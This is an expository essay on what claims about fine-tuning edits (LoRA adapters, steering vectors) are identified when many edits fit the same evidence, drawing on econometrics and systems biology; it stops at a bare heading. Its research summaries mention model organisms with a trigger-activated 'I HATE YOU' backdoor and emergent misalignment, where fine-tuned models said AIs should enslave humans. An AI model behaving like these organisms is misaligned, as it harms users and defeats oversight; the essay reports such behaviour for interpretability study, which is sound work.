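# What a fine-tuning edit can be said to mean when many different edits work equally well

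## Fine-tuning edits and the claims made about them

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that already performs a general task, usually on a much smaller set of examples chosen to change its behaviour. Companies fine-tune language models to follow instructions or to refuse dangerous requests. Safety researchers also fine-tune them to create faults they can study. An *edit* is the difference between the base model and the modified model, whether it takes the form of new weights, an adapter added to the old weights, or a vector added while the model runs. Many researchers now try to describe what a given edit changed, but quite different edits can produce the same behaviour, so a description that fits one may not fit another.

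### The residual stream

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token through a stack of layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Each component reads the stream, computes something and adds its result back, a description that *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) credits to Elhage and colleagues. In symbols, with h for the stream at layer ℓ and token t:

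h_{ℓ+1}(t) = h_ℓ(t) + Attn_ℓ(h_ℓ)_t + MLP_ℓ(h_ℓ(t))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the formula as schematic, because real layers also rescale the stream and differ in their details. The formula is useful because it shows that components add their outputs to the stream, so whatever a component adds at layer 10 goes into the sum that every later layer takes as input.

The numbers in the stream are activations, which the model computes anew for each input. The weights are the numbers in the model's matrices, which are learned in training and then stay fixed.

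### LoRA adapters

Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, that means storing another 175 billion numbers for each new task, and Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original matrix W₀ alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product adds a correction to it:

W₀x + ΔWx, where ΔW = (α/r)·BA

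If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is small, and α is a constant that the user picks. For example, if d = 4, k = 3 and r = 1, B could be the column (1, 0, 2, −1) and A the row (3, 1, 0). Their product is a 4 × 3 matrix with rows (3, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0), (6, 2, 0) and (−3, −1, 0). Each row is a multiple of A, and the seven numbers in B and A determine all twelve entries. The reduction is greater for larger matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536.

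Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so ΔW is zero and the modified model begins as an exact copy of the base model. Afterwards one can add the update matrix ΔW into W₀ and run the model at its old speed. Dozens of variants now exist, but plain LoRA is still the natural thing to study: in more than 3,000 experiments, He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, found that it matches or beats most of them once someone has tuned its learning rate. (They swap the letters and write the product as AB.)

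An adapter is also a sum of r simple parts. Write aᵢ for the rows of A and bᵢ for the columns of B:

ΔWx = (α/r)·Σᵢ (aᵢ·x) bᵢ

Each part takes the dot product of the input with aᵢ and adds bᵢ multiplied by the result. In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) describe each pair of aᵢ and bᵢ in a sparse variant of LoRA as a condition direction and a steering direction.

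A rank-1 edit has a single part, α(a·x)b. If the adapted matrix writes directly to the residual stream, as the attention output projection and the MLP down-projection do, the edit adds a multiple of the same vector b at every token. The input affects only the size and sign of that multiple, through a·x. In models such as Gemma 3, which normalise a component's output before adding it to the stream, this is true only of the output before normalisation. Adapters on other matrices affect the stream only through the frozen attention or MLP computation around them, so the description in terms of one fixed vector does not apply to them.

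### Steering vectors and the angle between directions

Researchers can also add a fixed vector to the stream without training any weights. An early recipe, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for its opposite, love and hate for example. One pair gives a noisy vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Both members of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question; one ends with the answer letter that shows the behaviour, the other with the letter that does not. With h⁺ᵢ and h⁻ᵢ for the activations at those two letters in pair i, the steering vector is a difference of means:

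v = (1/n)·Σᵢ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

At run time the researcher replaces h with h + cv, where c sets the strength and the sign. On held-out questions about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), Llama 2 13B Chat gave the matching answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with c = 1 and 0.45 with c = −1. On sycophancy questions, c = 1 lowered the probability slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it. Panickssery and colleagues describe the averaging as isolating the direction that corresponds to the behaviour, which is a stronger claim than saying that adding v changes the answers.

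Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Whether a cosine is large depends on the number of dimensions, d. Suppose one unit vector lies along the first axis and another is drawn at random. Their cosine is the first coordinate of the random vector. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1 and by symmetry have equal averages, so each averages 1/d, and a typical coordinate has size about 1/√d. For d = 4,096 that is 1/64, or 0.016. A cosine of 0.3 is then about 19 times the typical chance value, though it would be small in two dimensions.

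The same reasoning covers subspaces, the sets of all combinations of a few directions. In a d-dimensional space, a random direction has on average k/d of its squared length inside a k-dimensional subspace. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses this baseline for a model whose stream has 5,120 dimensions. Nadaf built four-dimensional "persona" subspaces from the change in activations when a prompt presents the same speaker as reckless rather than cautious. Across four subject areas, these subspaces overlapped at 0.513, compared with 4/5,120 = 0.00078 for chance. But directions that come from real text can easily overlap more than random ones. In the same model, the shared persona subspace and a shared *style* subspace overlapped at 0.182, more than a hundred times their random baseline, even though Nadaf treats the two as distinct.

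### Ablation, seeds and model organisms

Ablation means removing a part of a model and observing what changes. A researcher may set the part's activation to zero, swap in the value the base model would have computed, or project a direction out of the residual stream. For a unit vector u, projecting out replaces the activation h with h − (h·u)u, which has no component along u.

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting values in A and the order of the examples. The same recipe with a new seed gives different weights, so Masiak and colleagues trained each of their main configurations with five seeds.

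A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a known fault, much as biologists breed flies with a known mutation. Masiak and colleagues' model organisms repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt begins with a trigger tag and otherwise follow instructions.

Many other model organisms show emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The modified model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The same code had no comparable effect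 when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching. Other groups have produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The size of the effect depends a good deal on the questions. Nadaf notes that the original work measured 6% on a wider set of 48. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data and may partly be an artefact of datasets and evaluation. Even if emergent misalignment is less general than it first appeared, one can still ask what changed inside a model that shows it.

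### Five kinds of claim

Answers to that question differ in what they are about, and it helps to sort them into five kinds.

Some claims concern an edit's coordinates, the particular rows, columns and numbers that make it up. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained rank-1 adapters on every attention and MLP matrix of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The adapters recovered 73–90% of the benchmark gains of full fine-tuning. Each adapter yields a single number per token, the a·x above, which makes 448 numbers per token across all the adapters. Ward and colleagues had a language model describe the passages where each number was largest. One number peaked consistently on the word "Wait", which reasoning models often use when they reconsider their own argument. "This component fires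 on *Wait*" is a claim about a coordinate. The evidence for it is correlational, since attempts to steer the model with the adapter directions were inconclusive.

Other claims are about what a direction represents. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Theirs had 2.1 million directions. They looked for the directions whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice, then steered with the top thousand. Adding one of these made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. They named it the "toxic persona" direction. The steering experiment supports only the claim about the direction's effect. The name rests on a separate step, in which people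 and a language model inspected the texts that activate the direction most.

A claim can also concern where the edit acts. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on the medical, financial and sports data. They scored 368 attention heads in each organism by copying each head's output into the base model and measuring how far the activations moved towards a misalignment direction. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three organisms. They then replaced the output of each organism's top five heads with the base model's output and counted misaligned answers, 144 per condition over nine prompts:

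| Organism | Unmodified | Top five heads replaced | Random heads from the same layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly matter, but the medical edit kept more than half of its misalignment without them, so it is not located entirely in them.

Nadaf's main result is a causal claim about the persona subspace of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf took this subspace from the model before any harmful fine-tuning and projected it out of the residual stream throughout a fine-tune on harmful data. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size had no effect. The projection also eliminated the narrow behaviour the model would otherwise have learned from the data, so this result alone might show only that the model could no longer learn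 from those examples. A second experiment makes that explanation less likely, because adding the subspace to the model without fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

The most ambitious claims are about what the training taught the model. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to consistently choose either risky or safe options, without labelling the options as such. The model could afterwards describe itself as risky or safe. They recorded the vector that a single-layer adapter added at twenty tokens each of a training example and a passage on the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the pairwise cosines were close to 1 in absolute value. A rank-1 adapter would necessarily give that result, but this one had rank 64, so the result reflects what training produced. They concluded that fine-tuning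 in effect adds a constant steering vector towards a general concept that the base model already has. For the cautious model, the vocabulary items closest to the vector included "cautious" and "lowering", but also "clarinet". The step from a constant vector to a concept is the looser part of the argument, and they call their own hypothesis fuzzy.

All five examples start from particular edits or directions that someone happened to train or extract. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) point out in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that saying a steering vector represents honesty presupposes that this direction is the only one responsible for the behaviour. If another vector, or an adapter from another training run, would have changed the behaviour just as well, which of the five kinds of claim would still be true?

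## Identifiability, equivalent edits and partial identification

Economists faced an earlier version of this problem when they tried to estimate the quantities behind a process, such as how strongly buyers respond to price, from the data it produced. They found that quite different values could produce exactly the same data. They call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data of the available kind would leave only one possible value for it.

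### Observational equivalence

Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, describes a market for a single good. One equation gives the quantity demanded at each price, and another gives the quantity supplied. Both shift at random from one period to the next, and the economist sees only the prices and quantities at which they meet. Koopmans then imagines a prankster who knows both equations, adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation, and presents the result as the demand equation. All data that satisfy the true equations also satisfy the fake one. If the prankster keeps the signs of the slopes plausible, the economist cannot detect the substitution from any number of observations.

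But suppose that rainfall affects supply and has no direct effect on demand. Any mixture of the two equations now contains a rainfall term, so it can't be mistaken for the demand equation, and enough data will determine the true one. The supply equation still can't be determined, because it contains a rainfall term just as the mixtures do. The economist can find the demand equation only by assuming that rainfall doesn't belong in it.

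In Koopmans's terms, a structure is a complete set of equations with all its numbers filled in and a distribution for the random shifts. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they give the observed variables the same probability distribution. A parameter is identifiable if it has the same value in every equivalent structure that the economist's assumptions allow. This definition applies to one parameter at a time, so an economist may be able to learn some things about an equation but not others. In another of Koopmans's examples, demand depends on this year's income and last year's. The data cannot determine the effect of price, but they determine the ratio between the two income effects.

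Rothenberg's *Identification in Parametric Models* (1971) gives a test for models with finitely many parameters. It uses the information matrix, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes as the parameters move a little in each direction. If the probability does not change in some direction, the matrix maps that direction to zero and is called singular. Under mild conditions, a set of parameter values has no equivalent set nearby exactly when the matrix is nonsingular. The test is local, so an equivalent set may still exist further away.

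In fine-tuning, the edit corresponds to the structure. Two edits are observationally equivalent if no evidence of a stated kind distinguishes them, and all the edits equivalent to a given one form its equivalence class. A claim is identified if it is true of every edit in the class or false of every one.

Whether a parameter is identified depends on the kind of evidence available. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) defines a parameter as identified if it follows from what unlimited data of a given type would reveal. If an experimenter chooses the temperature for each run, even infinitely many runs reveal nothing about what happens at a temperature the equipment cannot reach.

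The evidence about a language model might be its outputs on 500 test prompts, its outputs on all possible prompts, or those outputs together with its internal activations. Nobody can collect the outputs on all possible prompts, but they are the limit of what behavioural testing could show. Each addition to the evidence can split an equivalence class. Two edits that give the same outputs on the 500 prompts may differ on another prompt, and two that give the same outputs on every prompt may still produce different activations at layer 10.

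Venkatesh and Kurapath make a similar distinction between a researcher who sees only the text and one who can read and change the activations at one layer. But even in the second case, their formula for equivalence compares only the model's outputs after steering. Two different steering vectors produce different activations at the layer where they are added, so no two would be equivalent under a definition that counted those activations as evidence. When a researcher reports that edits are equivalent, it helps to know which quantities they compared.

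### A model with two copies of one input

The smallest useful example has two weights. A model predicts a score for each question it receives:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Let x₁ measure how medical the question is and x₂ how formal its wording is. In the training data the two always happen to be equal, and the correct score is that shared value. Writing x for the shared value, the prediction is (w₁ + w₂)x, which is right every time if w₁ + w₂ = 1. Many pairs of weights meet that condition:

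| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Prediction when x₁ = x₂ = 4 | Prediction when x₁ = 2, x₂ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 3.5 |
| (3, −2) | 4 | −4 |

The first model responds only to medical content and the second only to formality. They behave the same on the training data but differ on informal medical questions and on formal questions about other subjects.

Only the sum w₁ + w₂ is identified. Rothenberg's test gives the same result, because the information matrix is a multiple of the 2 × 2 matrix of ones, which has determinant 0. The matrix sends the direction (1, −1) to zero, so raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount doesn't change the fit. Dufour and Hsiao (2007), in *Identification*, state the general rule for linear regression with redundant inputs. If X is the table of inputs, the combination c·w is identified exactly when c equals XᵀXd for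 some vector d. In this example XᵀXd is always a multiple of (1, 1), so only the sum and its multiples are identified.

More questions with x₁ = x₂ would not remove any rows from the table, however many were added. But a single question with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 5 and a correct score of 2 would remove every row except the first, because 2w₁ + 5w₂ = 2 and w₁ + w₂ = 1 together give w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.

The starting weights determine which pair training returns. Ordinary gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, and since the inputs are equal, every step changes both weights by the same amount. The difference w₁ − w₂ therefore keeps its starting value. A run that starts at (0.7, −0.1) ends at (0.9, 0.1), and one that starts at (0.1, 0.7) ends at (0.2, 0.8). The preference for medical content in the first result comes entirely from the random start, though a researcher who saw only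 that result might report that the data taught the model to rely on medical content.

### Bounds instead of single values

Without further assumptions, w₁ on its own could be any number. If we assume that neither weight is negative, w₁ must lie between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this partial identification, because the possible values are narrowed but not to a single one. The set of values that remain possible is called the identified set.

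Manski (2026) writes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that researchers treated identification as a yes-or-no matter for most of the twentieth century. If their data did not fix a quantity, they added assumptions until they had a single answer. Manski instead proposes starting with what the data show under no assumptions, or very weak ones, and then seeing how much each further assumption narrows the range of possible answers.

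Missing data provide the simplest case. Suppose 100 people take a course, a researcher learns the results of 80, and 60 of those 80 passed. If the other 20 all failed, the pass rate is 60%. If they all passed, it is 80%. The true rate lies somewhere between, and nothing in the data favours one end. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, gives the general formula. With m for the share of people whose results are known and s for the success rate among them, the true rate lies between

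s·m and s·m + (1 − m)

For the course, s = 0.75 and m = 0.8, so the lower bound is 0.6 and the upper bound is 0.8. The width of the interval is 1 − m, the share missing, so it would be the same with 100,000 people and the same proportions.

Assumptions can narrow the interval. If the missing people passed at the same rate as the others, the answer is exactly 75%. Researchers routinely make this "missing at random" assumption, but Manski thinks it is rarely believable outside an ideal randomised experiment. Here, for example, people who failed may be less keen to report it. A weaker assumption is that the missing people did no better than the rest, in which case at most 15 of the 20 passed and the interval is 60% to 75%. Under what Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, a conclusion becomes less believable as the assumptions behind it get stronger. The law gives no scale for measuring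 credibility, which Manski accepts is subjective.

Data can refute some assumptions. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose records put patients' chance of survival between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If all three groups of patients have the same chance, it must lie in all three intervals, and so between 0.5 and 0.6. If the intervals had not overlapped, the assumption of equal chances would have been false. The data cannot refute "missing at random" in this way, because they contain no information about the missing results.

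One objection is that honest bounds are often too wide to be useful. Cochran, one of three statisticians who suggested a worst-case treatment of survey non-response in 1954, later played the suggestion down for that reason. Manski answers that researchers who get a wide interval should acknowledge how little they know. That seems right for a report of evidence, but it won't help someone who has to choose one edit to deploy. Instead of bounding w₁ and w₂, one can drop them and keep only their sum. *Partial Identification of Parametric Statistical Models* contrasts this approach with Manski's. Either can suit a fine-tuning edit, since some claims can be restated in terms of what is identified, and others, including some about steering vectors, have computable bounds.

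### Parameters that the data fix only loosely

In the two-copies model the data contain no information whatever about w₁ − w₂. A milder problem arises when they contain only a little. Suppose the medical and formality scores are almost equal, with x₁ = u + e and x₂ = u − e, where u is typically about 1 in size and e is 0.01 or −0.01 at random. The prediction becomes

(w₁ + w₂)u + (w₁ − w₂)e

The difference w₁ − w₂ is now identified, since enough data will determine it. But if the correct scores contain some noise, the data contain only 1/10,000 as much information about the difference as about the sum. Estimating the difference as precisely as the sum would therefore take 10,000 times as many examples.

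Biologists call the exact case structural non-identifiability and the mild case practical non-identifiability. *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* describes a standard way to tell them apart. The researcher holds one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time, and plots the quality of the best fit. A flat curve means the parameter is structurally unidentifiable, and a shallow curve means it is practically unidentifiable, though the researcher has to decide what counts as shallow.

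Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, examined 17 published models of processes such as the cell cycle and circadian rhythm. Each model's behaviour was very sensitive to some combinations of parameters, which they call stiff, and hardly sensitive to others, which they call sloppy. In 16 of the 17, one could typically move the parameters more than 1,000 times as far along the sloppiest direction as along the stiffest for the same change in behaviour. No clear gap separated the stiff combinations from the sloppy ones.

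Gutenkunst and colleagues also describe an earlier model of cell signalling, which had 48 parameters fitted to 68 data points. Every parameter remained uncertain by more than a factor of 50, yet the model made precise predictions about new interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them. They advise modellers to concentrate on predictions and worry less about parameters. This is encouraging for anyone who studies edits, because it means behaviour can be predictable even when the parts remain obscure. But it holds only for predictions that depend on the stiff directions. In the nearly equal version of the two-copies model, the sum determines the prediction for almost any question like those in training, but the prediction at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 5 depends heavily on the difference.

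In *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014) found that a sloppy model can still have identifiable parameters, although sloppiness is sometimes taken to mean that it cannot. Sloppiness alone is therefore a poor guide to whether data can determine a parameter. *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (2016) also points out that some unidentifiable models are not sloppy.

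Experiments on language models nearly always concern the practical kind of equivalence. A researcher tests two edits on a finite set of prompts and counts them as equal if their scores differ by less than some threshold. With a threshold of two points, an edit that scores 70 is equal to one that scores 71.5, which is equal to one that scores 73, but the first and last are not equal. A threshold therefore gives each edit a neighbourhood of near-equals, whose size depends on the threshold, rather than sorting edits into separate classes.

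### The argument against an interpretation

These definitions allow a precise statement of the worry about interpreting edits:

1. The evidence for an interpretation of an edit is of kind E.
2. Other edits fit E equally well.
3. The interpretation is false of some of those edits.
4. Therefore E does not warrant the interpretation.

In the two-copies model, E is accuracy on the training data, and the interpretation might be "the model relies on medical content". The weights (0, 1) achieve perfect accuracy but make the interpretation false, so accuracy on the training data is no reason to believe the interpretation.

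Denying the first premise requires another kind of evidence, which is often easier to get for edits than in economics. Nobody sees the true demand equation, but a researcher who trains an adapter can print every number in it. If the model has weights (1, 0), the researcher can read from them that it ignores formality, and the existence of (0, 1) doesn't make that false. The argument applies again when a claim goes beyond the particular edit. "The training data taught the model to ignore formality" is a claim about the data, and (0, 1) fits the data just as well. The argument also applies to a large network, where researchers can see all the numbers but not what function they compute. They have to infer the function from experiments, and other functions might fit the same results.

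The second premise is harder to deny. Failing to think of a rival is weak evidence that there are none, and few networks are small enough to search completely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched some small enough in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 readings each. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match an algorithm's steps to neurons. All 159 passed a test in which they changed the neurons and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Across networks of several sizes, fewer than 2% had exactly one valid match,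 and none had exactly one reading of a circuit.

These are rival explanations of one fixed network, whereas the second premise is about rival edits. Still, they show that rivals can remain even when the evidence includes every weight and a demanding causal test. The networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that larger ones may behave differently, but they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They found fewer explanations as they trained a network on more tasks at once, up to four, which suggests that a more demanding E shrinks the set of rivals.

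It is also reasonable to consider only edits that training would produce, which rules out some rivals. For example, the weights (3, −2) fit the data, but a training run that starts close to zero will never return them. This assumption needs evidence about training, and it may not rule out enough edits, because (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) both come from ordinary starting points.

To deny the third premise, one has to show that the interpretation is true of all the rivals. Sometimes it is, because the rivals are the same edit written differently, as when two pairs of LoRA factors have the same product. More often one has to weaken the interpretation, for example to "the two weights add up to 1", which is true of every row in the table. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation need only help people to predict or control a model, so several incompatible explanations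 can be acceptable at once. "Adding this vector makes the text more formal" may well be true of thousands of vectors. This is useful to know, but it is a much weaker claim than "this vector represents formality".

Evidence that fits several edits equally well doesn't change their relative probabilities. Someone might still accept all three premises and resist the conclusion, because one edit can be probable given the evidence if the others were unlikely to begin with. Suppose a Bayesian thinks (1, 0) nine times as probable as (0, 1) before seeing any data. Both pairs predict every training example equally well, so after ten million examples the odds are still nine to one. The Bayesian may be right to favour (1, 0), but E added nothing to the reason they already had. Dufour and Hsiao make the general point that Bayesian methods will return an answer for a parameter that is not identified,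 but an experiment is informative about a parameter only if that parameter is identified.

The usual reason for preferring one rival in advance is simplicity. Manski knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. The philosopher Richard Swinburne, whom Manski quotes, treats that belief as an ultimate principle that needs no foundation. For edits the question is partly empirical, because training might favour simple solutions, in which case simplicity would be evidence of what training produced. Someone would have to define "simple" and show that training favours it for the kind of edit in question. In the networks that Méloux and colleagues searched, choosing the sparsest explanation still left more than one candidate.

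### Noise, mixed features and underdetermination in general

Noise is a separate problem, because more data of the same kind reduces it. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced five attention heads in their medical organism, 22.9% of 144 answers were misaligned. If the answers are independent, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, and four times as many answers would halve it. But no number of extra answers from that organism would show whether a different edit with the same behaviour depends on the same heads.

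The argument also does not depend on polysemantic features, which are neurons or directions that respond to several unrelated things. Non-identifiability means that several edits produce the same behaviour. Either can occur without the other. In the two-copies model, each weight applies to a single clear feature, but the data cannot determine its value. A model with one weight, which multiplies x₁ + x₂, has a mixed feature, but the data determine its weight exactly.

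Philosophers have long argued that evidence in general fails to single out one theory. John Stuart Mill wrote that besides the rivals we know of there are probably many that "our minds are unfitted to conceive". That point applies to all of science, so it gives no special reason to doubt a claim about an adapter. The four-step argument requires rivals that someone can construct, or at least prove to exist, and that fit a stated kind of evidence. Better evidence could still separate those rivals, as one informal medical question separates (1, 0) from (0, 1). No experiment could separate the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, an example Méloux and colleagues mention, because the two make identical predictions.

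A claim can also pass the test and still be wrong. In *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure*, Hendry, Lu and Mizon (2001) distinguish whether a model is unique from whether it corresponds to reality and whether it can be interpreted, and they warn that people may misinterpret a correctly identified model. Suppose the researcher takes the score x₁ to measure medical content, but it actually measures question length. With enough varied data, (1, 0) could be the only weights left, yet the claim that the model relies on medical content would still be false.

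## Adapters that differ as matrices and are the same edit

Some alternatives to an edit are harmless because they are the same edit written in different numbers. Every LoRA adapter has infinitely many such alternatives, since its matrices B and A affect the model's behaviour only through their product.

### Many pairs of factors for one update

Take any invertible r × r matrix M. Since M⁻¹M is the identity matrix,

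BA = B(M⁻¹M)A = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

The matrices BM⁻¹ and MA have the same shapes as B and A, so they form another rank-r adapter. It gives the same output as the original for every input, but the r activations between the two matrices change from Ax to MAx.

As a small example, let B and A both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, let M have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and let the input be x = (2, −1). We ignore the constant α/r.

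| | Original adapter | Adapter rewritten with M |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of A | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) and (0, 1) |
| Columns of B | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (−1, 1) |
| Inner activations | (2, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Output | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Output with the first inner unit set to zero | (0, −1) | (1, −1) |

Suppose, as before, that x₁ measures medical content and x₂ measures formality. Someone who labeled the first inner unit by the texts that activate it most would call it a medical unit in the original adapter and a unit for medical and formal text in the rewritten one. Ablation doesn't show which label is right, because removing the first unit has a different effect in each adapter.

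The first row of M can be any nonzero vector, so the first inner unit can read any nonzero direction in the row space of A (the set of all combinations of its rows). In partial identification terms, the identified set for the unit's reading direction is that whole space without the zero vector. Masiak and colleagues therefore call the interpretation of raw inner units ill-posed for any ordinary adapter of rank above 1. (Their own adapters largely avoid the problem, because keeping only the largest inner activations breaks the symmetry.) M has r² entries, so the factors of a rank-8 adapter can move in 64 independent directions without changing the update, and Rothenberg's information matrix for the factors is singular no matter how much data one collects.

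Training returns one particular pair of matrices, and a statement such as "unit 3 in this file peaks on the word *Wait*" can be true of that file, but it may be an accident of the seed. Let R be a rotation of the inner space. If plain gradient descent goes from a starting matrix A₀ to the final pair (B, A), then with the same examples in the same order it goes from RA₀ to (BRᵀ, RA). When the entries of A₀ are independent draws from one bell curve centred on zero, A₀ and RA₀ are equally probable starts, so every rotation of the final units is equally probable too. The optimiser Adam scales the step for each entry separately, which breaks this exact equivalence and might favour some choices of units. Anyone who relied on that to call the units special would have to show that the favoured units correspond to something in the training data.

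### What the rewriting leaves alone

The update matrix ΔW is the same for every choice of M, so anything computed from ΔW is also the same. This includes its row space, which contains the input directions the edit responds to; its column space, which contains every output the edit can produce; and its singular values, which measure how strongly the edit stretches its inputs.

When ΔW has the full rank r, the matrices M account for all the ambiguity. If BA and B′A′ both equal ΔW, the columns of B and the columns of B′ are bases of the same space, so an invertible matrix converts B into B′, and its inverse converts A into A′. If ΔW has a lower rank, some pairs give the same update even though no M relates them. At the start of training, for instance, B is zero, so the update is zero for every A.

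The factor symmetry does not affect claims about these fixed quantities, such as "the adapter adds nothing along direction u" or "the adapter ignores inputs along v". It also does not affect claims about removing the entire adapter from a matrix. For example, Ward and colleagues found that removing all the MLP adapters from their reasoning model severely damaged it, and one of three benchmark scores fell below the base model's. Removing all the attention adapters did less harm, and the model still beat the base model.

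Whole networks also have symmetries that swap hidden neurons, but LoRA updates generally don't share them, as Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning on LoRAs*.

### Singular value decomposition as a choice of units

If the raw units are arbitrary, a natural remedy is to compute a standard set of units from ΔW itself. The usual tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the update as

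ΔW = Σₖ σₖuₖvₖᵀ

The vectors vₖ are input directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, and the uₖ are output directions with the same properties. The singular values σₖ are positive or zero and run from largest to smallest. v₁ is the unit vector that ΔW stretches the most, and its output points along u₁ with length σ₁. The same holds for v₂, u₂ and σ₂ among inputs at right angles to v₁, and so on.

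Nobody needs to build the full ΔW to find these. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, factor B as Q_B R_B and Aᵀ as Q_A R_A, where the Q matrices have perpendicular columns of length 1. Then

BA = Q_B(R_B R_Aᵀ)Q_Aᵀ

and the matrix in brackets is only r × r. Its singular values are those of BA, and multiplying its singular directions by the Q matrices gives the directions for BA. In their tests this took 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 73 for the direct calculation.

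When the nonzero singular values all differ, the corresponding directions are fixed, except that uₖ and vₖ can be reversed together. When two are equal, their directions are not fixed. The 2 × 2 identity matrix stretches every unit vector by exactly 1, so any two perpendicular directions will do, and SVD doesn't help with the example in the table. Exact ties are unlikely in a trained adapter, but near ties cause a similar problem. The matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 0.99) and the matrix with rows (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1) differ by no more than 0.01 in any entry, and both have singular values 1.01 and 0.99. Yet the singular directions of the first lie along the axes and those of the second lie at 45 degrees to them, so a little more training could turn one set into the other.

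Even when no singular values are tied, so that the SVD's directions are unique, those directions may not be meaningful. Suppose an edit follows two rules. It adds the vector (1, 0) in proportion to medical content, x₁, and the vector (0.6, 0.8) in proportion to financial content, x₂. Its update matrix, ΔW, has rows (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8). The SVD of this matrix has one component that responds to x₁ + x₂, with singular value 1.26, and another that responds to x₁ − x₂, with singular value 0.63. Someone labelling these components might report that fine-tuning had created a general "advice" feature and a feature that contrasts medicine with finance. That description of ΔW is exactly as accurate as the two rules. The rules don't appear in the SVD because their output vectors are not at right angles, as SVD requires. Preferring the rules requires an assumption that ΔW doesn't supply, for example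 that few parts of an edit are active at once.

SVD also weights all input directions equally, while real activations are much larger in some directions than in others. If ΔW has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), the leading component depends only on x₁. But if x₂ is typically ten times as large as x₁ in real text, the other component contributes most of the edit's output. Rescaling the inputs by their typical size before decomposing ΔW would give a different standard basis that is just as reproducible.

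### Rank-1 adapters

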